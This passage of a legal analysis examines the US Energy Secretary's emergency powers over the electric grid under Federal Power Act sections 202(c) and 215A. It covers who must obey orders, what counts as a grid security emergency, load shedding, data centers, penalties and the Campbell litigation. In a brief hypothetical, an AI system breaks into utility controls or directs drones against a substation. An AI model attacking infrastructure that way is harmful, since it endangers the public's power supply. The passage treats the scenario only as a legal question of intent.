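This is the closest DOE has come to ordering customers off the grid. If DOE had granted PJM's request, a utility could have disconnected a data center from the grid against the owner's wishes, which is the first physical step in shutting the site down. But PJM wanted the disconnection so that the site's generators would start and households would keep their power. To stop the computers, a government would also have to keep the generators off, and none of these orders requires or suggests that.

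Texas enacted a similar power in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which lets ERCOT have large new loads cut off or moved to backup generation, with a default threshold of 75 megawatts, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas retail power and PUCT rules for AI data centers*. That power also requires a shortage on the grid.

### Who has to obey

Section 202(c) does not specify whom the Secretary may order, but DOE's 1981 rules apply it to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. An investor-owned utility clearly qualifies. A grid operator such as PJM owns no lines or plants, but it directs how others run theirs, and DOE has addressed dozens of orders to grid operators on that basis.

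The rules expressly count municipalities, government agencies and cooperatives as entities. But a regulation can't override the Act's exemption for local governments and many cooperatives, so the rules don't settle whether an order binds them. DOE can argue that section 202(c) doesn't specify who can be ordered to act, while section 202(b) only allows orders against a "public utility", a term that excludes the exempt bodies. On that argument, Congress could have repeated the term in section 202(c) if it had wanted the same limit in an emergency.

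DOE acts as if the exemption didn't matter. Its 2026 orders went to city-owned utilities in Florida and to Guam's public utility, among others. Many of these recipients had asked for their orders, so they had no reason to dispute DOE's authority to issue them.

The Craig coal plant in Colorado is a better test. Its co-owners include the Platte River Power Authority, which belongs to four Colorado cities, and Tri-State, a cooperative. Both asked DOE to reconsider its order to keep the plant available. According to POWER, they argued that the order was unwarranted and would not "best meet" DOE's own goal, which is an objection to the order's merits. Tri-State's case would be weak evidence about other cooperatives anyway, since FERC has regulated Tri-State as a public utility since 2019.

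There is a different doubt about ERCOT, because its wholesale market lies outside FERC's authority. DOE has issued ERCOT several orders, but ERCOT requested each of those described here, so an order it did not want would be new. The Secretary would probably argue that section 202(c) is one of the specific exceptions to the Act's usual limits and does not require the power to cross a state line.

Customers are the hardest case. The backup generation orders direct "backup generation resources" to comply, which in practice means the companies that own them. A data center company with diesel generators owns generation facilities, so it fits the literal words of DOE's rules. But the rules describe a corporate entity as "a private or public corporation (utility)", and a company that makes electricity only for itself, and only when the grid fails, is not a utility in any ordinary sense. DOE also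 said in 1981 that the rules did not cover hospitals or industrial cogenerators, which suggests that they don't cover such a company either.

If DOE is right, its authority over such a customer comes from the generators, and it can order the owner to run them. Whether it can order the owner to keep them off is the same untested question as whether it can curtail a power plant. A customer with no generators is not an entity under the rules, and the Secretary could reach it only through the utility that serves it.

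### How long an order can last

Section 202(c) has no general time limit, though the requirement that an order "best meet the emergency" implies that it should end when the emergency does. Congress added a 90-day limit in 2015, but it applies only to an order that may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental law. Such an order also cannot require power outside the hours necessary to meet the emergency.

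DOE can renew an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Before each renewal, it must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake. DOE must adopt each condition that agency considers necessary, unless it publicly explains why that condition would prevent the order from dealing with the emergency.

Most modern orders fall under the limit because they let power plants or diesel generators exceed their permits. An order to disconnect a site might also fall under it if the site's generators then had to run for longer than their permits allow. If a harsher order also kept the generators off, it would cause no pollution, so the limit would probably not apply. H.R. 7977, a bill now before Congress, would remove that difference by making every order under the section expire after 90 days.

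## What counts as a grid security emergency under section 215A

Congress ended the causes in section 202(c) with "or other causes" but left no such opening in section 215A. The Secretary can use section 215A only during a "grid security emergency", which the U.S. Code defines by a short list of events and the harm they must do to the grid. An event has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Cause:** It is a cyberattack ("a malicious act using electronic communication"), an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a direct physical attack.
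- **Target:** A cyberattack, pulse or storm must be able to disrupt electronic devices or communications networks that critical electric infrastructure, or defense critical electric infrastructure, needs in order to work reliably. A physical attack must strike that infrastructure itself.
- **Effect:** The event has significant adverse effects on the reliability of that infrastructure. If the cause is a cyberattack, pulse or storm, it must produce those effects by disrupting the devices or networks.
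- **Timing:** All of this is either happening or in "imminent danger" of happening.

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can disable electronics. It can come from a nuclear weapon exploding high in the atmosphere or from a device small enough to hold in one hand. A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun. It can drive currents through long power lines and ruin transformers, which change the voltage.

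The definition requires a particular cause as well as a serious effect, so even a very large blackout can fall outside it. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* (Stockton 2018) recounts that it began when power lines sagged into overgrown trees while a utility's alarm system was failing. More than 500 generating units and 400 transmission lines shut down within eight minutes. Nobody had attacked the grid, so the blackout would not have been a grid security emergency, although DOE issued a section 202(c) order that day.

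Section 215A is broader than section 202(c) in one respect. Since the Campbell ruling, section 202(c) has required a risk of harm from inadequate electricity supply, but section 215A requires only harm to reliability. For example, if hackers disabled a control room's monitoring systems on a mild day, every customer might still have power, but operators could miss the next fault and let it spread.

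The two powers can also overlap. In its rule on section 215A (Federal Register, 2018), DOE describes the power under that section as a supplement to the one under section 202(c). If a cyberattack left a city short of electricity, the Secretary could probably act under section 202(c) without waiting for the President.

### Which infrastructure counts

Section 215A sets a low bar for critical electric infrastructure. A bulk-power asset, "whether physical or virtual", qualifies if losing it would "negatively affect" national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A rival bill would have covered only assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact", according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Grid Cyber Security Act* (2011).

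The exclusion of local distribution is a bigger limit. The Senate committee noted that the exclusion, as regulators then interpreted it, left out virtually all the grid facilities in some large cities, such as New York. An attack that blacked out a city by disabling only its local wires might therefore not qualify.

Defense critical electric infrastructure fills part of this gap. The term means any electric infrastructure that supplies a facility the Secretary has designated, unless the facility's owner or operator also owns or operates that infrastructure. The infrastructure and the facility must both be in the lower 48 states or Washington, D.C. The Secretary may designate a facility only if it is critical to the defense of the United States and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier.

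Defense critical electric infrastructure includes local equipment. If a small substation supplies a designated naval base, an attack on the substation could be a grid security emergency even if the rest of the region is unaffected. The base's own wires and generators would not count. The statute doesn't require the facility to be military, so the Secretary could designate a private factory or data center that the country's defense depends on.

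Military bases depend heavily on the commercial grid. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Grid Reliability and Infrastructure Defense Act* (2010), a report on an earlier version of section 215A, quoted a Pentagon advisory board's finding that 99 percent of the electricity used at military installations came from outside the bases. The board also found that, in most cases, neither the grid nor a base's backup power was reliable enough for an outage lasting months.

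### How close and how serious the danger must be

The statute does not define "imminent" or "significant". The House committee wrote in 2010 that an imminent threat is urgent, impending or near at hand, but not necessarily "immediate in time". Courts might give this view little weight because the committee was explaining a bill that never became law. However, section 215A's definition of a grid security emergency closely follows the one in that bill.

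Attempted cyberattacks on the grid are constant. Stockton quotes a former head of PJM as saying it faced 3,000 to 4,000 hacking attempts a month, and he describes malware that went undetected in utilities' control systems for at least three years, until 2014. If every intrusion counted as a grid security emergency, the country would always be in one, so the important question is whether an intrusion is about to cause serious disruption. Stockton suggests looking for signs that an adversary can operate freely inside utility networks, especially during an international crisis.

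For the seriousness of the effects, he suggests borrowing from NERC, which defines three kinds of large-scale failure:

- cascading failures, in which one outage triggers others that operators cannot contain
- uncontrolled separation, in which the grid breaks into isolated islands
- instability, in which generators fall out of step with one another

None of these is a legal requirement. Stockton would also let the President act on a smaller event, such as an attack that cut power to a cluster of major defense installations. A council of grid operators wanted DOE to reserve its emergency authority for "true widespread emergencies", but the statute requires significant effects on reliability and doesn't specify how large an area they must cover.

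Stockton thinks some vagueness is useful because a published threshold would encourage adversaries to stay just below it. But he warns that the President's advisers could disagree in a crisis about whether the threat was serious enough.

### The President's determination

Only the President, not the Secretary, can declare a grid security emergency. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), an emergency is "declared" once the President has issued a written directive or determination identifying it and provided it to the Secretary.

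The President must also promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress of the determination's contents and justification. Congress does not have to approve the determination, and section 215A does not require the President to publish it.

The President's written determination has to be based on an emergency that fits the definition. A bank robbery would not qualify, even if the President called it a grid security emergency. But the definition leaves the President a lot of room to judge how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

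### How Congress settled on the list

Members of Congress worked on versions of this power for more than six years. They worried that NERC's ordinary process for writing standards was too slow for a cyberattack. Its first cybersecurity standards had taken about three years to write. In 2006, a government study called Aurora showed that a hacker could take over a generator's controls and severely damage the generator by pushing it out of step with the grid. The House committee complained in 2010 that NERC had still not proposed a standard directly addressing this weakness.

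The committee also had reasons for including solar storms and electromagnetic weapons. It cited an estimate that a solar storm as strong as one in 1921 could permanently damage more than 350 transformers and leave up to 130 million people without power. Replacing a large transformer could take two years or longer. More than a dozen countries had done research on portable electromagnetic weapons, which can work through walls and are hard to trace.

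The House and Senate took different approaches:

| | House bill, 2010 | Senate bill, 2011 | Section 215A, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Cyberattack, pulse, solar storm, physical attack | Cyber threats only | Cyberattack, pulse, solar storm, physical attack |
| Must a cyber act be malicious? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the President act first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who issues the orders | FERC | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Energy |
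| Basic time limit | 1 year | 90 days | 15 days |

The House passed its bill, the GRID Act, by voice vote in June 2010. The Senate energy committee replaced the text with a version that covered only cyber threats, and the full Senate never acted on it. The committee tried again in 2011 with the bill shown in the table.

In May 2015 Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced a House bill. The Chemical Facility Security News blog post *HR 2271* (2015) described it as extending the ideas in a recent Senate cybersecurity bill to other threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Legislation* (2016) records that a provision on critical electric infrastructure in H.R. 8, the House's broader energy bill, went into the FAST Act. The law firm Van Ness Feldman says this happened in the final stages of drafting.

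Congress kept the House's list of threats and the requirement that the President act first. It gave the power to the Secretary instead of FERC and made the orders last for a much shorter time. It also left out a major part of the 2010 bill that would have let FERC order lasting fixes for grid weaknesses before an attack.

The House committee explained why it included each threat, but not why it left out hurricanes and heat waves. Congress probably omitted them because it wanted a power for new and partly secret threats that might require action within hours. Utilities had long experience with bad weather, and section 202(c) already covered the shortages it caused.

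### Four examples

**A solar storm** is the easiest case, because satellites can detect the eruption on the sun before the storm reaches the grid. If forecasters expect serious damage, the President can declare an emergency in advance. A challenger could object that the storm has to disrupt an "electronic device" and that a transformer isn't one. But a severe storm would probably also disrupt the electronic equipment that controls and protects the grid, and the House committee plainly had damaged transformers in mind.

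If hackers switched off several high-voltage substations and a region began to lose power, the attack would qualify as a grid security emergency because it is a malicious act that disrupts essential devices and harms reliability. An attack on one small rural substation probably wouldn't have significant enough effects to qualify, unless the substation served a designated defense facility.

**A heat wave** does not qualify, however many people lose power, because section 215A does not cover that cause. It belongs under section 202(c). If hackers attacked during the heat wave, their attack could qualify, and the strain on the grid would make significant effects more likely.

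A cyberattack on banks that leaves the grid untouched is not a grid security emergency, even though it is a malicious act using electronic communication and could badly damage the economy. It doesn't qualify because the banks' computers aren't essential to the grid's reliability. Other outside threats that do no harm to the grid don't qualify for the same reason. The definition of critical electric infrastructure mentions "economic security", but only to describe what would suffer if part of the grid failed.

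### Whether a "malicious act" requires human intent

The statute doesn't define "malicious" either. In everyday English, a malicious act is one meant to cause harm. If a software company accidentally sent a faulty update that shut down several control rooms, the effects could be as bad as those of an attack, but the act would not be malicious.

The drafting history supports this reading. The 2011 Senate bill covered acts that disrupt the grid's devices or pose "a significant risk" of doing so, whether or not they were malicious. Congress instead enacted the House's wording, which required malice. Congress also put solar storms on the list, which shows that it knew how to include a cause with no intent behind it.

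A person may act maliciously without wanting to harm the grid. In *United States v. Gullett* (1996), a federal appeals court held that "maliciously" in a law on arson and bombing covers someone who willfully disregards the likelihood of damage. By that standard, a criminal who releases self-spreading ransomware, knowing it will probably reach utilities, acts maliciously toward them.

If a person told an AI system to attack the grid, that person's act would be malicious and the system would be the tool. If a developer kept running a system despite knowing that it would probably attack utilities, the reasoning in *Gullett* might apply. It is hardest to say whether an act is malicious when a system breaks into a utility's controls although nobody wanted or expected it to.

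A President could argue that "malicious" describes the act, not whoever is behind it. The statute doesn't require that a person commit the act, and people call software malicious without supposing it has a mind. An opponent could respond that malice is normally a state of mind, and that people call software malicious because of what its author intended. DOE's 2018 rule slightly supports the second view, because it mentions a "maliciously motivated" emergency while discussing how to preserve evidence of a crime.

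The text doesn't settle this, and a President would probably have to decide before anyone knew who or what was responsible. The House committee noted that cyberattacks are very hard to trace, and the statute allows a declaration when there is only an imminent danger of a malicious act. An intrusion that looked like a deliberate attack would probably justify a declaration, even if investigators later found that no human had intended it.

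The part of the definition that covers physical attacks doesn't use the word "malicious", so if drones controlled by an AI system struck a substation, the government would only have to show that this was a "direct physical attack". The word "attack" also suggests hostility, but not necessarily a human attacker, since people speak of shark attacks.

It is also unclear whether an electromagnetic pulse has to be malicious. The definition covers "a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse", which could mean a malicious act that uses a pulse, or any pulse at all. The Department of Energy's proposed rule, *Grid Security Emergency Orders* (2016), said a pulse can be "accidental, incidental, or malicious", which fits the broader reading. The department dropped that sentence from its explanation of the term in the final rule. The 2010 House bill fits the narrower reading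 better, because another part of it referred to "malicious acts using electronic communications or electromagnetic pulse".

### Whether a President has ever declared one

No President is known to have declared a grid security emergency from the law's enactment in December 2015 through the end of 2025. In 2018 Stockton described the first declaration as a future event. He quoted Bruce Walker, then an assistant secretary of energy, who spoke that March of preparing for "any future grid security emergency". The 2026 DOE orders described in earlier sections all relied on section 202(c).

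Stockton expected a public declaration to set off a "media frenzy", so one would be hard to miss. But the President could declare an emergency secretly, because section 215A requires only that the President give the declaration to the Secretary of Energy and notify Congress.

President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system in May 2020 and a "national energy emergency" in January 2025. He relied on other laws for both, so neither allowed the Secretary to issue orders under section 215A.

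## What a section 215A order can command, and who must obey it

Once the President has identified a grid security emergency, the Secretary may order "emergency measures". Section 215A doesn't list them, and there is no public example of such an order. A lawyer working out what one could require would have to rely on the statute's wording, DOE's 2018 rule, and the work of people who have planned for an attack.

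### "Emergency measures"

Measures ordered under section 215A must be ones the Secretary considers necessary "to protect or restore the reliability" of the grid equipment that the section covers, including the equipment that supplies designated defense facilities. The ordinary meaning of "measure" includes switching something off as well as switching it on. Section 202(c) is harder to use for a cutoff because every action it lists is a way of supplying power.

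Load shedding fits this wording well, because reliability concerns the network as a whole. Section 215, which covers reliability standards, defines reliable operation as keeping equipment within its limits so that a disturbance doesn't cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. By that definition, a grid that drops a tenth of its customers to avoid collapse is still operating reliably. Section 215A doesn't adopt this definition, though it takes several other terms from section 215.

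Stockton cites a joint U.S.–Canadian task force's finding that shedding enough load in time would have kept the 2003 blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio. Section 215A orders would be of little use without load shedding, and Congress can hardly have wanted the Secretary to manage an attack on the grid without being able to order it.

The Secretary could probably also order a region to isolate itself from its neighbors, which grid operators would do by opening the breakers on the lines between them. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton 2026), a study of how to protect the grid from a Chinese attack, proposes dividing the grid into large "power islands" if cascading failures are imminent. Stockton considers orders to do this "well within" the Secretary's authority under section 215A, and notes that section 202(c) focuses on connecting facilities. He is arguing for his own proposal, but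 the text of section 215A supports him, since keeping a neighbor's collapse from spreading plainly protects reliability.

The Secretary could tell a transmission company or grid operator how much load to drop and leave the choice of circuits to the local utilities, as happens in ordinary load shedding. This would address a possible objection that utilities usually shed load on local distribution circuits, which are generally outside federal jurisdiction. The objection doesn't apply to designated defense facilities, since section 215A also covers the local lines that serve them.

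### The limit that applies to every measure

Any order the Secretary issues under section 215A must protect or restore the reliability of the grid equipment that the section covers. DOE acknowledged this in the preamble to its 2018 rule, writing that an order "must 'protect or restore'" that infrastructure.

If the President declared an emergency because a severe solar storm was coming, the Secretary could order a utility to disconnect an aluminum smelter to reduce the strain on overloaded transformers. But the Secretary could not use the same emergency to disconnect the smelter to stop it from poisoning a river, because stopping the pollution would not help protect the grid.

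The Secretary has more freedom in deciding who loses power. If a region has to shed 500 megawatts, section 215A doesn't specify which customers should be cut off first. An order that cut off the polluting smelter first would still protect the grid, even if the Secretary also welcomed the shutdown. But that justification would last only while the region needed to shed load.

### How DOE would issue an order

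Congress told DOE to write procedural rules within 180 days of the law's enactment in December 2015. DOE took more than two years. Its rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2018, sets out these steps:

1. **Recommendations.** After the President's declaration, an internal DOE council chaired by the Deputy Secretary meets at least once, assigns tasks and advises the Secretary.
2. **Consultation.** As far as time allows, DOE consults NERC, the affected companies, FERC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, other federal and state agencies, and the Canadian and Mexican governments. It also consults the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, the industry's main channel to the government in a crisis.
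3. **Communication.** DOE sends the order by the quickest suitable means. It tries to declassify what it can, and may give key employees temporary access to information that remains secret.
4. **Clarification or reconsideration.** A company subject to the order can write to the Secretary to ask for either. DOE urges companies to do so immediately if an order is unclear, technically unworkable or in conflict with other regulations. The company must keep complying in the meantime unless the Secretary suspends the order.
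5. **Expiry or renewal.** The order expires after at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but needs a new written determination from the President each time.
6. **Early termination.** The Secretary may end an order early after finding that the emergency is over and that the companies have sufficiently carried out the required measures. A company subject to the order can petition for this, but has to show both.

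The Code of Federal Regulations lets the Secretary use procedures other than these steps if the emergency calls for them. DOE also says a declaration does not stop utilities from taking urgent action on their own, so they don't have to wait for an order.

The 15-day limit requires the President's involvement in each renewal but doesn't cap the total length of an order. If an attack destroyed large transformers that took two years to replace, the Secretary could keep an order in force for that whole period by renewing it nearly fifty times.

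For each renewal, the President must determine either that the emergency continues or that the measure "continues to be required". The second option lets an order outlast the attack, for instance while a damaged region is still rationing power. It probably doesn't let the President extend an order for an unrelated reason, because a reissued order is still an order for emergency measures and must serve the same purpose.

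### What the utilities asked for

Thirteen organizations commented on DOE's proposed rule. APPA, LPPC, NRECA and TAPS jointly filed *Comments of American Public Power Association, Large Public Power Council* (2017), mainly on behalf of city-owned utilities, cooperatives and utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines.

The associations had supported giving DOE an emergency power, but they were uneasy that section 215A contained "no expressly articulated limiting principles" on the nature of the orders. They asked DOE to work with the industry and NERC as soon as possible to "spell out" what it might order. They argued that expert engineers run the grid in real time, and that an order based on incomplete information could do more harm than a delay. They also argued that consulting the industry during an attack would not replace planning beforehand.

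The associations somewhat overstated the problem, because section 215A limits the purpose of an order. Still, a utility can't tell from the text which measures to prepare for.

DOE responded by adding a definition of "emergency measures" that repeats the statute. It promised more outreach and joint exercises, but the rule doesn't name any specific measures. DOE also rejected suggestions that would have restricted its authority, including one that the coordinating council vet orders before the Secretary issues them. It said it needed flexibility because nobody could predict what an emergency would require.

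Flexibility is reasonable, since a fixed list might omit a measure needed against a new kind of attack. But DOE could have published examples without limiting the Secretary to them. Because it didn't, the rule leaves unclear whether the Secretary can order load shedding.

### Template orders and exercises

Stockton, a former Pentagon official, tried to fill this gap in 2018. He proposed that DOE and the industry draft "template" orders in advance, specific enough for each utility to plan and train for but easy to adapt during an attack. He suggested different measures for each stage of an emergency:

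| Stage | Less disruptive | More disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Attack imminent | Add reserve generation, postpone maintenance, staff backup control centers | Separate regions into power islands |
| Attack under way | Suspend wholesale electricity markets | Shed load by priority |
| Restoring power | Help transport replacement transformers | Move working transformers to more important sites |

During a freeze in February 2011, ERCOT ordered rotating outages that affected 4.4 million customers. Stockton thought rotating outages could be too risky during a severe attack, and that they treated a military base or a hospital like any other customer. His alternative was to shed load by priority, so that utilities would keep serving the most important sites and leave others without power. He wanted government officials, and ultimately the President, to make those choices and take the political blame.

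Utilities sometimes cut customers off as a precaution. In 2012, Consolidated Edison shut off power to part of lower Manhattan before Superstorm Sandy's floodwater could destroy energized equipment, which let it restore service much sooner. Stockton suggested considering orders for similar shutoffs before an attack. But he warned that an enemy's intentions are harder to predict than a storm, and that it was unclear how much a shutdown would help against particular cyberattacks.

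The industry has explored some of these ideas in GridEx, an exercise that NERC runs every two years to simulate attacks on the grid. By 2018, participants were looking at how to form large power islands from existing equipment. Stockton called islanding a "huge-regrets" option because it would badly disrupt service even if the attack never came.

In his 2026 study he favored planning for it anyway. Under phased orders, operators would first start additional power plants and confirm their load-shedding plans, and would open the connecting lines only if the threat grew. Operators in regions that depend on imported power would begin shedding load gradually just before the separation. California could never serve all its customers as an island, so some would go without power for as long as the separation lasted.

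A former regulator told Stockton that giving the President this trigger seemed risky: "We could have an X post and the entire grid would segment". Stockton expects a more careful process, based on intelligence that utilities don't have.

He also reported that DOE and the industry had made "only limited progress" on template orders. They had discussed only how to restore power, including which defense facilities to reconnect first, and not how to protect the grid before or during an attack. More than ten years after Congress created this authority, utilities apparently still had no agreed template for an order to shed load.

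### Who can receive an order

An order can apply to NERC, to the regional entities that enforce its standards, or to anyone who owns, uses or operates either critical electric infrastructure or its defense counterpart. NERC and the regional entities don't run the grid, so they couldn't disconnect anyone, but NERC could spread instructions through the information-sharing center it operates for the industry.

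Transmission companies and grid operators are the most obvious recipients of a section 215A order, because they own or operate the equipment the section protects. City-owned utilities and cooperatives can receive orders too, because their usual exemption from the Act doesn't apply to this section.

The outer limit of the bulk-power system is less certain. The four associations asked DOE to apply FERC's more precise definition of the "bulk electric system", which generally covers equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. DOE declined and kept the broader statutory definition, so a company near the limit might not know whether it was covered until it received an order.

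### Whether a large data center is a "user"

A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts directly from a transmission line uses that line in the everyday sense. Federal regulators already apply the word "user" under section 215, which covers users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system. In *Texas RE Update* (Henry and Quigley, 2026), staff of the regional entity for ERCOT's area reminded grid companies that FERC's regulations require every user, owner and operator to register.

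Some of section 215A's wording supports the opposite reading. The section lets FERC arrange for companies to recover the costs of obeying an order if they can't do so through the prices of "electric energy or services sold by such owners, operators, or users". This suggests that Congress was thinking of users that sell electricity, such as a small utility that relies on a larger company's lines. One of the four associations described its members as users in this sense. When Congress referred to defense facilities as customers in the same provision, it said that they "rely upon" the infrastructure, not that they use it.

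Early interpretations were also narrow. In 2018, DOE expected orders to go mostly to businesses in bulk power transmission and control, and Stockton wrote that the Secretary could issue them only to power companies. A court might also worry that a broad reading would count every household with electricity as a user.

None of these objections is decisive. The cost provision doesn't require every user to sell electricity, and some data centers sell services to the grid, such as cutting their demand when asked. DOE was predicting who would receive orders, not interpreting the word "user". A court could exclude households by limiting the term to customers connected directly to the high-voltage network. A large data center with such a connection is probably a user, while one supplied through a local distribution line probably isn't.

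Under section 215A, the infrastructure a user relies on must also be critical electric infrastructure or defense critical electric infrastructure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 5026*, the section's 2010 forerunner, would have covered any user of the bulk-power system. A major regional line would usually qualify as critical, but a short line that serves only one data center might not.

Some data centers could qualify as owners instead. Henry and Quigley listed categories that a large electricity customer might already fit, such as owner of transmission facilities or of certain generators. A data center with its own high-voltage substation or large solar array might therefore have to register now, whether or not it counts as a user.

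### Registering large computing loads

In 2026, NERC began creating a separate category for large computing sites. Under its first draft, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a "Computational Load Entity" would have to register if it met all of these criteria:

- It uses electricity for computing or hosts others who do.
- It contributes to a total load of at least 20 megawatts.
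- It connects to the bulk-power system at a single point, at 60 kilovolts or more.
- It hosts at least 1 megawatt of computing load.

The draft covered companies that host other people's computers because data center owners often rent space to tenants. Meanwhile, NERC prepared an alert calling for action on the risks from data centers, but addressed it to transmission companies and grid operators, not to the data centers.

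In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file initial standards for computing loads by December 31. FERC said it expected the registration criteria by then too. It noted that NERC had documented several disturbances in which computing loads had caused or contributed to grid instability.

NERC revised its draft on August 19. The revision split the category into owners and operators of computing loads and raised the thresholds (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, and as written they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance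 Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

FERC's July order relied on section 215 and didn't mention section 215A. But if FERC approves the registration of large data centers, DOE will have a better argument that they are also users under section 215A. A court wouldn't have to accept that argument, since registration under one section doesn't determine who is covered by another. Registration also wouldn't show that disconnecting a data center was necessary to protect the grid.

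### Ordering the utility instead

The Secretary may not need to prove that a data center is a user. If the data center connects directly to the transmission system, the Secretary could order the company that owns the line to open the breakers that supply it. That company plainly owns bulk-power equipment, and it can act without the data center's cooperation.

The Secretary's authority is less clear if a local utility supplies the site, because local distribution is not part of the bulk-power system. Stockton thought it "might be reasonable to assume" that the Secretary could give orders to local utilities that serve critical facilities, at least until DOE or a court clarified the matter. Many local utilities own equipment that automatically disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. NERC registers some utilities solely because they own this equipment, which supports treating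 them as part of the system that keeps the larger grid stable. If the Secretary can't give orders to the local utility, the Secretary could order the transmission company to cut off the utility's substation, but everyone else served by that substation would lose power too.

The utility would also have to consider how quickly to cut the power. A grid that suddenly loses a very large customer has more power than it needs, and its voltage and frequency can rise enough to make generators disconnect. If an order required cutting power to several large data centers at once, grid operators might want to do it in stages, and could ask DOE to clarify or change the order.

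Under DOE's rule, only an entity "subject to" an order can ask DOE to clarify, reconsider or terminate it. In this case that would be the utility, not the data center.

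## How orders are enforced, challenged and reviewed

A company that receives an order under either section must obey it as soon as it takes effect, even if it thinks the order is unlawful. Asking DOE or a court to review the order does not suspend that duty. Review can also take much longer than the order lasts. In the Campbell case, the D.C. Circuit ruled 476 days after DOE issued an order that ran for about 90 days.

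### Penalties for disobeying

Both emergency powers are in Part II of the Federal Power Act, and the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* makes it unlawful to violate an order issued under that part. Congress set the civil penalty at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, and inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the figure did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in federal funding left the government without the October 2025 price data it needed. At the current rate, a utility that defied a 90-day order for all 90 days could owe about $143 million.

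Before fining the company, "the Commission" must give notice and a chance for a public hearing, and must consider how serious the violation was and whether the company tried to fix it. In November 2025, a federal court in North Carolina considered FERC's penalty process in a case about alleged market manipulation. According to Troutman Energy Report, the court ruled that FERC may assess a penalty, but the government must then take the case to a new jury trial in federal court.

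It is also unclear which agency would impose the penalty. When DOE handles challenges to its own emergency orders, it reads "the Commission" in the Act's review provisions to mean DOE. But FERC's regulations list the civil penalty among those within FERC's jurisdiction.

Someone who "willfully and knowingly" violates an order also commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 a day. A separate provision allows up to five years in prison for willfully doing anything the Act declares unlawful. That includes violating an order, so a prosecutor could argue that the prison term applies too. A defendant would reply that Congress set a lesser punishment specifically for violating orders.

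Penalties come too late when the government needs immediate compliance, but the Act also lets it ask a federal district court for an injunction, which the court can grant "upon a proper showing". A company that disobeyed the injunction would risk being held in contempt.

A city-owned utility could have a duty to obey a section 215A order and still not owe a fine for ignoring it. The penalties apply to any "person", and the Act's definition of that word leaves out municipalities.

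### Why utilities usually comply first

There seems to be no reported case of a penalty for defying a section 202(c) order. One reason is that most recipients wanted their orders. Klass and Owen write that DOE had never issued such an order on its own initiative before Campbell.

Consumers Energy had not asked for its order, but it obeyed. The order arrived at the start of the Memorial Day weekend, and the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that argued against DOE in the case, cites the company as saying that the orders cost more than $600,000 a day. The maximum penalty is more than twice as much. A utility may also be able to recover the cost of obeying an order from its customers, but regulators would be much less likely to let it recover a fine. The D.C. Circuit noted that Consumers Energy had joined the lawsuit to protect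 its right to recover its costs.

The law also protects companies that comply. Section 202(c) protects them from environmental liability, and section 215A from liability for breaking other Federal Power Act rules, such as reliability standards.

A utility ordered to disconnect one customer would have even less reason to resist. It would lose some sales by complying, but the customer would bear most of the harm, and the utility could be penalized for refusing.

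### The route to court

Section 313 of the Act sets out how to challenge an order. The U.S. Code gives these steps and deadlines:

1. **Request for rehearing.** The challenger has 30 days from the date of the order to ask the agency to reconsider. The request must include every objection, because a court generally won't consider one that the challenger left out.
2. **The agency's response.** The agency has 30 days to act. If it does nothing, the challenger may treat the request as denied, which lawyers call denial "by operation of law".
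3. **Petition for review.** The challenger then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

The order stays in force throughout, unless the agency or the court issues a stay, which suspends it.

FERC used to extend the second step by issuing "tolling" orders, which kept a request pending for months. The D.C. Circuit ended this practice in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020), a case about a nearly identical provision in the Natural Gas Act. An agency can still explain its reasons later, but it can't make challengers wait for them before going to court.

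Only an "aggrieved" party to the agency's proceeding can use this route. This is a problem for emergency orders because DOE can issue them without holding a proceeding. Michigan dealt with it by requesting permission to intervene and rehearing in the same document. The owner of a disconnected site could try this too, even if DOE had sent the order only to the site's utility.

### The Campbell timeline

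The first Campbell order took this route:

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | DOE issues the order | 0 |
| June 2025 | Challengers request rehearing | Within 30 |
| July 24, 2025 | Challengers petition the D.C. Circuit | 62 |
| July 28, 2025 | DOE gives notice of denial by operation of law | 66 |
| August 2025 | The order expires and a second one replaces it | About 90 |
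| September 8, 2025 | DOE explains why it rejects the objections | 108 |
| March 17, 2026 | DOE files its brief in court | 298 |
| May 15, 2026 | The judges hear argument | 357 |
| September 11, 2026 | The court vacates the order | 476 |
| December 7, 2026 | The court refuses to rehear the case | 563 |

The challengers were in court after only two months. Most of the delay came afterwards, with nearly ten months of written arguments before the hearing and another four months between the hearing and the decision. The dates of DOE's notice and its later explanation come from a brief published by Earthjustice, and the court filing dates come from the Climate Litigation Database.

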